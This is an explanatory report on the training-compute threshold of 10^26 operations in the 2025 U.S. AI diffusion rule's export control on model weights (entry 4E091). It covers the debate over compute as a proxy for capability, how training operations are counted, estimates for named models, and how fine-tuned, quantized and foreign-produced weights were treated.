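# Training-Compute Criteria for Controlling Model Weights in the 2025 U.S. AI Diffusion Rule

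## What the rule controlled and why it counted training operations

The AI diffusion rule was a January 2025 U.S. regulation that restricted exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces U.S. export controls on civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military applications). The rule added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items in BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), unless the developer had published them. No earlier U.S. export control had applied to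 model weights, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*.

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

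### Weights and the problem of copies

An AI model is a long series of calculations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Its designers first choose how to arrange the calculations (the model's architecture) and write the arrangement in code. The outputs are meaningless until developers train the model on large quantities of data. During training, an optimisation algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the numbers that decide how heavily each calculation counts. Those numbers are the weights ("parameters" in 4E091). After many rounds of adjustment, the weights hold what the model has learned.

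Architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can reconstruct them. Weights are much harder to reproduce, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. Copying them takes only ordinary computer equipment, since the finished weights are a file. BIS based its case for controlling weights on this difference. A thief who gets the file can immediately send it anywhere in the world, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The thief also gains permanent use of everything the model can do. Developers usually add safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, for example, a biological weapon, but someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily.

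The rest of this report uses several terms from export law. An export sends an item out of the United States, whether by shipping goods or by transferring a file to a server abroad. A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within a single foreign country. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction, which the exporter has to apply for. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations for any exporter whose transaction meets the conditions. BIS also announces in advance whether it will tend to approve or refuse applications. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant should expect a refusal unless it can make a strong case.

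### Two controls and three groups of countries

The rule covered both ways of obtaining a powerful model's weights: training the model and copying the weights. Because training needs chips, BIS turned its existing chip controls into a worldwide licence requirement, with broad exceptions for close partners and ceilings for most other countries. One of these ceilings applied to national validated end users, which were data-centre operators that BIS would approve in advance for a particular country. It kept them about 12 months behind the size of chip cluster that BIS expected the most advanced models to need. Copying needs only access to the file, so 4E091 required a licence for the weights themselves, again worldwide.

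BIS placed no new restriction on access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A customer in Brazil could keep using a model whose weights the developer could not freely send there.

BIS would treat a shipment of weights according to its destination and the recipient's nationality. The listed countries were the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). BIS chose them because their governments had acted to prevent the diversion of controlled goods to unauthorised users, and because it expected firms there to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The countries of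 concern were Macau and the destinations in Country Group D:5 of the EAR. That group includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Haiti and Cyprus, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Most of the world belonged to neither group. Gibson Dunn notes that this included Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the European Union.

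For weights above the threshold, BIS would presume approval of a licence application if the destination was a listed country and presume denial otherwise. However, a broad licence exception let a company headquartered in a listed country send weights anywhere except the countries of concern without applying, if the facility storing them met specified security standards. Headquarters mattered as well as location, so the Paris office of a Beijing company was not treated like a French company.

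### Why BIS counted operations

BIS wanted to control the weights of only the most advanced models at any given time, mainly because controlling less advanced ones would have achieved little. Weights of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered models of that class. BIS also judged, citing agreement among technical experts across the U.S. government, that the next generation of models, at 10^26 operations and above, would make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

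BIS identified frontier models by the number of operations used to train them, known as training compute, which it called a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It pointed to research showing that performance depends largely on a model's number of parameters, the amount of data it learns from and the compute used to train it. Researchers disagreed about whether parameters or data mattered more, but BIS wrote that they broadly agreed that, for a fixed architecture, more compute goes with better performance. Training compute was also convenient because developers of advanced models set a compute budget before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute a model will use. BIS added that better measures might appear and that it would consider them.

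Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already required developers to report to the government at 10^26 operations.

### Whether compute tracks capability

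The agreement that BIS relied on assumes a fixed architecture. Critics of compute thresholds focus mostly on what happens when architectures, data and training methods change, as they do every year. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Hooker's evidence came partly from a public leaderboard of openly available models, where over two years a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model of the day. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. Hooker attributed such results to cleaner data and better optimisation, and noted that using more compute when running a model can also change what it can do.

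The leaderboard comparison is a weaker objection to the AI diffusion rule than it looks, because it ranks models by parameters, while BIS counted training operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as many operations as a large model trained on little. Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^26 over another number. BIS later gave a reason, which was that weights below that threshold were widely available. This explains where a control could still work, but it doesn't establish that danger begins at 10^26. Hooker proposed a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk.

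Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on the data), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these links is perfect. They defend using compute because they think no other measure has the same combination of advantages. A regulator can know how much compute a model will use before it is trained, whereas capability tests can only be run once the model exists. Compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Developers also have little incentive to game it, since for a given method less compute means a worse model. Cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26-operation run costs about $70 million, so a threshold at that level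 doesn't affect small firms.

They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to identify models for notification and testing, and that the test results should then decide which restrictions apply. The Institute for Law & AI agrees in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* and wants a mechanism for updating the threshold.

The AI diffusion rule fits this defence only partly. Under the 2023 executive order, a developer that crossed 10^26 training operations had to notify the government and share its security measures and test results. Under 4E091, crossing the same threshold meant that the weights needed a licence, with a presumption of denial for most of the world. Heim and Koessler hold that cruder proxies should carry less burdensome and less final consequences, and a presumption of denial meets neither condition. In BIS's favour, they accept some precautionary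 measures at the threshold if the regulator can lift them later. The licence exception also gave companies from listed countries a way to avoid the licence requirement, and BIS added an indirect test of capability by excluding models that were no more capable than the best published one.

Since 2025 the dispute has shifted from the size of models to the kind of training they get. Developers used to devote nearly all their compute to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. They now add large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards good answers. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o. The reasoning training probably used less than a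 tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, though o1 also uses more computation on each answer. The paper estimates that using the same operations for more pretraining would hardly have changed the score. Two models can therefore have nearly the same total of training operations even though one is far more capable.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures that bear on the middle of Heim and Koessler's chain. He was arguing against a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to make pretraining loss a common speed limit for the industry. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined benchmark index.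 GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, which should give it the highest score of the four, but it scores 137. BIS counted operations rather than loss, but the case for counting operations depends on loss tracking capability, and on these figures that link is loose wherever developers use a lot of reinforcement learning.

Sources also disagree about whether a fixed threshold would cover too many models or too few. In 2025 the usual worry was too many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before, and Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time. Some leading models then turned out smaller than the trend implied. GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. That article attributed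 the change to a chip shortage and more efficient ways of turning compute into performance, and expected scaling to resume.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. By his account, 4E091 would have let the weights of some of the world's strongest models leave the United States without a licence.

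*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the line are not dangerous. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many small sites, could undo the first condition. The second is in doubt because of the Claude figures, and because a model can become more capable without further training if it works longer on a question or drafts many answers and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing training-compute regimes places any obligation on this computing at the time of use. It still recommends compute thresholds as a pre-screen, roughly the position Heim and Koessler took two years earlier.

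Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, although the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The venture capitalist David Sacks objects that a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's framework tries to avoid this by also requiring that a developer have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That combination suits a law about how companies behave, but it would suit an export control much less well, because stolen model weights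 are equally dangerous whatever their developer earns.

Another fix is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Under such a definition, an exporter would have to test its own model and keep track of other developers' models before it knew whether it needed a licence.

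## Which operations counted toward the 10^26 threshold

BIS set the training-compute threshold in the heading of entry 4E091: "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" (Copies of the rule that lose the superscript print the number as 1026.) Three technical notes under the heading define its terms. Two further notes exempt some models, mainly those with published weights and those no more capable than the best published model.

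### The wording of the heading

BIS classified model weights under the code 4E091. The 4 stands for the control list's computer category, and the E stands for technology, the EAR's word for technical information such as blueprints and manuals. Software is marked with a D instead.

BIS defined parameters as "any value learned during training" and gave network weights and biases as examples. A bias is a number that the model adds rather than multiplies by. BIS set no minimum number of parameters, so it is unclear whether a file holding a tenth of a model's weights would have needed a licence.

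The entry does not define an artificial intelligence model. In the preamble, which explains the rule, BIS described the control as covering "dual-use" models, but it left that word out of the entry's heading. A model that forecasts the weather or generates video would therefore have needed a licence at 10^26 operations, just as a chatbot would.

The words "trained utilizing" limit the count to training, so operations that a finished model performs when it answers customers don't count.

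The amendments to the regulations, the only part of the rule with legal force, set the threshold at 10^26 operations "or more". Summaries often say "more than" 10^26, partly because BIS used both phrases in the preamble. The difference matters only at exactly 10^26, but a developer could well choose a round number for its compute budget. A developer that wanted to stay outside the entry had to budget for less than 10^26.

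### What BIS meant by an operation

The second technical note defines operations as the mathematical operations used for pretraining and "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning the pre-trained model". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt a model to a task or a style. The note doesn't name reinforcement learning, but "any subsequent training" must include it, since reinforcement learning adjusts the weights.

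The wording of 4E091 closed a gap in the 2023 executive order. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order was unclear on whether fine-tuning counted. The paper recommends counting fine-tuning only where it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because a statistically significant improvement in a language model (about 2%) appears once fine-tuning uses roughly 14.4% of that compute. The rule set no such minimum and counted every operation of later training.

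In 2024 Heim and Koessler gave several reasons for leaving fine-tuning out of the total. It used little compute compared with pretraining, so including it would hardly change the total. It was also impractical to measure, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and downstream companies do much of the work. They knew of an exception in Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pretraining. Now that developers of large models use a lot of reinforcement learning, the first reason is much weaker, and BIS's broader definition looks like the better choice.

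The definition excludes "the collection and curation of the input training data". Developers often run smaller models over billions of web pages to grade them and discard the bad ones, and none of that computation counted. By contrast, Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, as Heim and Koessler quote it, includes computation from all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces). BIS counted synthetic data generation only under conditions in the third technical note.

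BIS also told developers to count the operations required for all steps of training, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This most naturally means that the count follows from the mathematics of the model and its training method. Two companies training the same design on the same data should get the same count, even if one company's chips spend half their time waiting for data.

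The note specifically includes pooling and convolutions, which are common in image models. Pooling merges neighbouring values and uses no weights. A convolution slides one small set of weights across an image, so each weight is used in many calculations per image. A developer that estimated operations from the number of weights alone would miss pooling and badly undercount convolutions.

BIS used the broad term "operations", while most of the literature uses "floating-point operations", or FLOP. Floating-point arithmetic represents numbers in a form of scientific notation, and nearly all large models are trained with it. BIS assumed floating-point arithmetic in its worked example, but its definition also covers integer arithmetic. Heim and Koessler had chosen "operations" for the same reason, to include every type of operation.

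### Counting from the model's design

BIS illustrated the count with a one-layer network that connects I inputs to O outputs. Every connection has a weight, so there are N = I × O weights. In the forward pass, the network processes a training example by multiplying each weight by its input and adding the result to a running total. This takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations.

The training algorithm then works backwards from the error in the output. It needs to know how much each weight contributed to the error, so that it can adjust the weight. It also needs to know how much each input contributed, so that it can pass the correction back to the layer before. Each of these calculations again takes a multiplication and an addition for every weight, so the backward pass takes 4N operations. The total is 6N per example, and training on D examples takes 6ND. (A network with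 a single layer has no layer before it and could skip half of the backward pass. BIS's figure is right for the layers of a deep network, which is the case that matters.)

Some technical papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. BIS counted them as two, so a reader has to double those papers' figures before comparing them with the threshold.

For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text:

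6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

Pretraining therefore takes 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the threshold. Suppose the developer then uses reinforcement learning to update the weights on 5 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts at problems. By the same formula, the updates take 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. The developer would now need a licence or a licence exception to send the finished weights abroad. The weights saved after pretraining stay outside 4E091, even though that file is the same size and differs only in its values.

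The formula is an approximation. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to filling gaps in its database of models, applies it to dense models and gives more exact formulas for each type of layer. For the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, Epoch AI adds up the layers and gets 7 × 10^18 operations. The approximate formula, applied to all 213 million parameters, gives about 9.6 × 10^18. Most of the excess comes from tables that convert words into numbers. The formula counts their parameters, but the model only looks values up in them and does no arithmetic. These tables hold a tiny share of the parameters in a model with hundreds of billions.

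Another simplification makes the shortcut's count too low. Transformers compare each token with the other tokens in the same passage, a step called attention, and these comparisons use no weights. Longer passages need more comparisons per token. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model has a conventional shape, with 100 layers that each handle about 20,000 numbers per token. By Epoch AI's formulas, attention then adds 3% to 7% to the count for 8,000-token training passages, depending on whether one includes comparisons that the model blocks out. For 32,000-token passages it adds 13% to 26%, which would take pretraining alone over 10^26. BIS asked for all steps to be counted, so a developer this close to the threshold would have needed the layer-by-layer count.

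### Estimating from chips and time

Outsiders seldom know a closed model's size or how much text it was trained on, but they may know which chips the developer used and for how long. They can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips reach. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30% to 50%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

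The example model could have been trained on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 105 days. An H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia lists twice that speed, but Kunal (2025), in *Working Notes*, points out that the listed figure applies only with sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros. At 40% utilisation the estimate is 9 × 10^25, the same as the count from the design. At 30% it is 6.7 × 10^25, and at 50% it is 1.1 × 10^26. Someone who knew only the chips and the dates therefore couldn't tell which side of the threshold the model was on.

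For this reason Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the design when it has the details. BIS didn't prescribe either method, but its illustration and the phrase about hardware limitations both suggest counting from the design. The developer can do this count because it knows the architecture and how many tokens it used.

### Cases the notes settled and cases they left open

BIS based its definition on a simple dense layer. The table applies the definition to the 500-billion-parameter model and to some situations where real training differs from that simple case.

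| Item | Treatment under 4E091 | Effect on the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on 30 trillion tokens | Counts in full | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates on 5 trillion tokens | Count as subsequent training | Adds 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Collecting and curating data | Does not count | None |
| Synthetic data: one closed model wrote 6 trillion of the 30 trillion tokens | Writing the data counts, and so does the closed model's own training | Adds 6 × 10^24 for the writing, plus the closed model's training operations |
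| Sampling the model's answers during reinforcement learning | Counts if learning from them takes more than 10% of operations; otherwise unclear | Adds about 5 × 10^24 |
| Discarded experiments and runs | No express rule; probably do not count | None |
| Steps repeated from a checkpoint after a crash | No express rule; probably do not count | None, or about 1.3 × 10^24 if they do |
| Mixture-of-experts design, with a tenth of the weights active | No express rule, but only operations performed can count | Cuts pretraining to 9 × 10^24 |
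| 8-bit arithmetic in place of 16-bit | No adjustment | None |

The counting rules were most detailed for synthetic data. Under the third technical note, a developer had to count extra operations for synthetic data only if more than ten percent of the training operations involved unpublished data from a single data-generation model. The extra operations were those used to generate the data and, if the data-generation model's weights were unpublished, those used to train it. BIS treated checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages of training) and fine-tuned variants as one model, so a developer couldn't get under ten percent by dividing the work among near-identical copies.

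Suppose a closed model, also with 500 billion parameters, wrote 6 trillion of the 30 trillion tokens, and its own training took 4 × 10^25 operations. Training on its text takes a fifth of the pretraining operations, so the note applies. Writing a token needs only a forward pass, at two operations per weight, so writing the 6 trillion tokens took 6 × 10^24 operations. Adding these and the closed model's own training raises the pretraining count from 9 × 10^25 to 1.36 × 10^26. If the owner had published the closed model's weights, the count would be only 9.6 × 10^25. If the closed model had written exactly 3 trillion tokens, or ten percent, the count would stay at 9 × 10^25, but one more document would raise it by almost half.

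If multiple closed models generated data used for more than 10% of the operations, the note required the developer to add the training operations of only one, whichever took the most. But BIS didn't specify whether each model had to exceed 10% on its own or whether their shares were combined. If two closed models supplied 8% each, the developer would add nothing under the first reading, but would add all the training operations of the model that took more under the second. The developer may not know that figure if the model belongs to another company.

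BIS ruled out double counting. If model A helped train models B and C, and both helped train D, the developer of D had to count A's training once.

Reinforcement learning raises a related problem, because the model generates its own training data when it samples answers to problems. The updates to the weights plainly count. The sampling is a step in the training process, so it arguably counts under the second note as well. In the worked example, the third note also supports counting the sampling, because the answers are unpublished data from a single model, checkpoints count as the same model, and learning from the answers takes 14% of all operations. If the model learns from each sampled token once, the sampling takes a third as many operations as the updates, which adds 5 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The ban on double counting stops the developer from adding the model's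 pretraining again.

The answer is less clear for a model with less reinforcement learning. If the updates take 9 × 10^24 operations, the total is 9.9 × 10^25. Learning from sampled answers accounts for only 9% of that, so the third note doesn't apply. Sampling would add 3 × 10^24 operations and put the model over the threshold, but only if "all steps" in the second note includes sampling. The entry didn't mention reinforcement learning, so a developer in this position would have had good reason to ask BIS for a classification.

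The method of counting matters even more here than in pretraining. In the largest reinforcement-learning job for MAI-Thinking-1, a model Microsoft released in 2026, 4,096 chips generated answers while 768 updated the weights, according to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. If all the chips ran at the same utilisation, sampling would take more than five times as many operations as the updates, or 8 × 10^25 in the worked example. Counting operations from the model's design instead gives 5 × 10^24. Much of the gap arises because chips generating text one token at a time spend most of their time fetching weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic. It is also unclear whether scoring the answers counts, since Microsoft's reward model was a fine-tuned version of a large model and each score took a forward pass.

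The experiments that precede a large training run most likely fall outside the count. Developers train many smaller models to find out which methods work, and Sholto Douglas, who researches reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has called this essential before a long and costly pretraining run, Transformer reports. These experiments can use a great deal of compute, but the heading refers to the operations used to train a particular model, and the experiments train other models, whose weights the developer discards.

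The same reasoning probably applies to a run that the developer abandons and restarts from scratch. It is less certain to apply when a developer averages the weights of several runs into one model, because every run has contributed to the result.

Crashes have a smaller effect. When a chip fails, a large run returns to its last saved checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. Lockwood calculates that the pretraining behind MAI-Thinking-1 lost 6.5 hours to repeats, against 459 hours of useful computing. The same proportion would be 1.3 × 10^24 operations in the worked example. Since BIS asked for the operations "required" to perform the steps of training, a repeated step should count once. An estimate based on chips and time includes the repeats unless someone subtracts them.

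MAI-Thinking-1 also shows how much the operation count for a mixture-of-experts model depends on which parameters are included. These models divide many of their weights into groups, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any given token, and that its pretraining used 30 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. With all the parameters, it gives 1.8 × 10^26, nearly double the threshold.

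BIS didn't mention mixture-of-experts models in the entry, but the hardware shows that the count from active parameters is right. The run used 8,192 of Nvidia's B200 chips for those 459 hours. A B200 has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips could have performed at most about 3 × 10^25 operations. At the 20% utilisation that Lockwood cites, they performed about 6 × 10^24, which matches the active-parameter count. Epoch AI also counts only active experts. Under 4E091, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters could therefore be far below the threshold while a dense model half its size, trained on the same amount of text, came close to it.

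Developers can store each number in training with 16 bits, or with 8 or fewer, which is less precise but faster. BIS counted operations without adjusting for their precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counted as much as a 16-bit one. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision either. However, BIS did adjust for precision when it controlled chips. Its measure of a chip's power, total processing performance (TPP), weights operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same TPP.

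Under 4E091, a developer that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would count the same number of operations but could finish in roughly half the time on the same chips. A fixed threshold therefore takes less chip time to reach as number formats shrink. NVIDIA now promotes a recipe for pretraining with 4-bit numbers, in which each group of sixteen numbers shares a scaling factor to preserve accuracy. Outsiders who estimate operations from chips and training time can make large errors if they don't know the format. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one chip for a week, whose unreported number format and chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four.

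### Models near and above the threshold

When BIS published the rule in January 2025, no model in Epoch AI's data exceeded 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first to do so. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The last column gives Epoch AI's label for the quality of each estimate.

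| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated operations | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | High-precision |
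| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |

The largest estimate for a model already public in January 2025 was about half the threshold. This is consistent with BIS's description of 10^26 as the level of the next generation of models. There is no figure for OpenAI's o1, which was also public by then.

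Few of these numbers come from the developers. Where Epoch AI knows a model's size and data, or the chips and training time, it uses the two methods described above. For several others, it estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, using models whose training compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 operations and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on how much computing they do per answer.

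Epoch AI's 90% confidence ranges for the estimates in its database extend a factor of 3 either way for estimates labeled "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". GPT-4.5 would be over 10^26 if its estimate were too low by a factor of two, and Claude Opus 4 would be under it if its estimate were too high by the same factor. Grok-3 would stay above the threshold even if its estimate were three times too high.

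Epoch AI also counts compute and models slightly differently from 4E091. Its database records fine-tuning compute separately, while BIS added it to the total, so a model listed just under 10^26 could have been over the legal threshold. Epoch AI also groups a base model with its further-trained versions. For example, it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, as one model, whereas an exporter would have had to consider each set of weights.

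As of September 2026, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. At least three models now have estimates above the threshold, though one of those estimates is speculative. The true number is almost certainly higher, since the leading companies have mostly stopped disclosing the figures needed for an estimate. A forum analysis, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, infers from the available hardware that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were probably sized for 10 to 25 times the compute of the original GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which would make that range about 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26.

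Projections made in 2025 give a rough idea of how many models would exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI forecast the size of the largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and run length, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it much as they had been in the past. It projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, or 10 if investment stalls and 80 if it booms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found two public models above the threshold in April 2025 and projected 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 (90% range).

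Both forecasts assumed that leading models would keep using more training compute. Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is a reason to expect a number in the lower part of Epoch AI's range.

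## Fine-tuned, quantized and distilled models

Developers usually make new models by altering weights they already have or weights another company has published. If 4E091 had covered only original weights, an exporter could have altered a controlled model slightly and sent the result abroad freely. BIS prevented this mainly by adding the operations used in later training to those used to train the original, so further training can never take a controlled model back below 10^26 operations.

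### How the total carries over

Suppose a bank receives the 1.05 × 10^26 model from the worked example and fine-tunes it on its own documents with 10^21 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the original count. The bank's version is still a 4E091 model, and the bank would need a licence or a licence exception to send it abroad. The purpose of the later training makes no difference. For example, training that removes information about making nerve agents would still add to a model's count, even though it would make the model safer to export.

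A model's total also includes the compute used to train the earlier versions it was built from. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a model built on it would reach the threshold once its later training came to 6.2 × 10^25, about 1.6 times the base. Models trained separately from the same base have separate totals. Only OpenAI would know whether it trained o3 afresh from GPT-4o or continued from o1's weights. If it started from GPT-4o, the reinforcement learning behind o1 would not count toward o3's total unless o1 also generated much of o3's training data. If it continued from o1, all of that reinforcement learning would count.

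Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and the model cheaper to run. The example model's 500 billion weights take up about 1 terabyte at 16 bits each and 250 gigabytes at 4 bits. Simple rounding involves no training, so it doesn't change the training-compute count. Some developers keep training while they round, so the model adapts to the lower precision. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this kind of training with 4-bit numbers, and the operations it uses would count as subsequent training.

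Rounding a model's weights probably doesn't remove them from 4E091, because the heading depends on how many operations went into training the model, and rounding doesn't change that number. An exporter might argue that a rounded weight is no longer a "value learned during training", which is how BIS defined parameters, but the argument is weak for the same reason. For weights produced abroad, BIS expressly settled the question.

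### Note 7 and weights produced abroad

Section 734.9(l)(1), the foreign direct product rule for weights, covered models trained abroad on U.S.-controlled chips. Under Note 7 to that section, the foreign-produced items in 4E091 included any that were trained further or altered after training, such as by fine-tuning or quantizing them.

Note 7 mattered because the foreign direct product rule depends on the hardware used to produce the weights. Suppose a company in France trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on controlled Nvidia chips, then fine-tuned and quantized it on chips that the rule didn't list. Without the note, the company could argue that the weights were last modified on machines outside U.S. jurisdiction. BIS explained in the preamble that the hardware used for further training would not affect whether the weights were subject to the EAR.

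The note is loosely drafted and, read literally, could cover any foreign model that someone fine-tunes, including one trained with 10^24 operations. The preamble supports a narrower reading because it discusses further training of an item that already falls under 4E091.

### The 25 percent allowance

BIS used a percentage as well as the running total in its conditions for validated end users, the data-centre operators it approved in advance. AGORA's archived plain-text copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes these conditions in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748. Under paragraph 7, an operator could not train a 4E091 model "in whole or in part" outside the listed countries without BIS's authorization. It also could not rent out computing for such training to a company headquartered outside them, but it could fine-tune a controlled model if the fine-tuning took no more than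 25 percent of the original model's training operations.

The allowance mostly helped companies such as American cloud providers with data centres in countries like Brazil. A separate condition barred controlled weights from facilities in those countries unless a company from a listed country owned or operated the facilities.

For an original model trained with 1.05 × 10^26 operations, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^25, which would take 25,000 H100 chips about a month at the speeds used in the earlier example. The limit rises with the original model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, so an operator could have fine-tuned it with up to 1.15 × 10^26 operations, but could not have used that many to train a new closed model at the same site.

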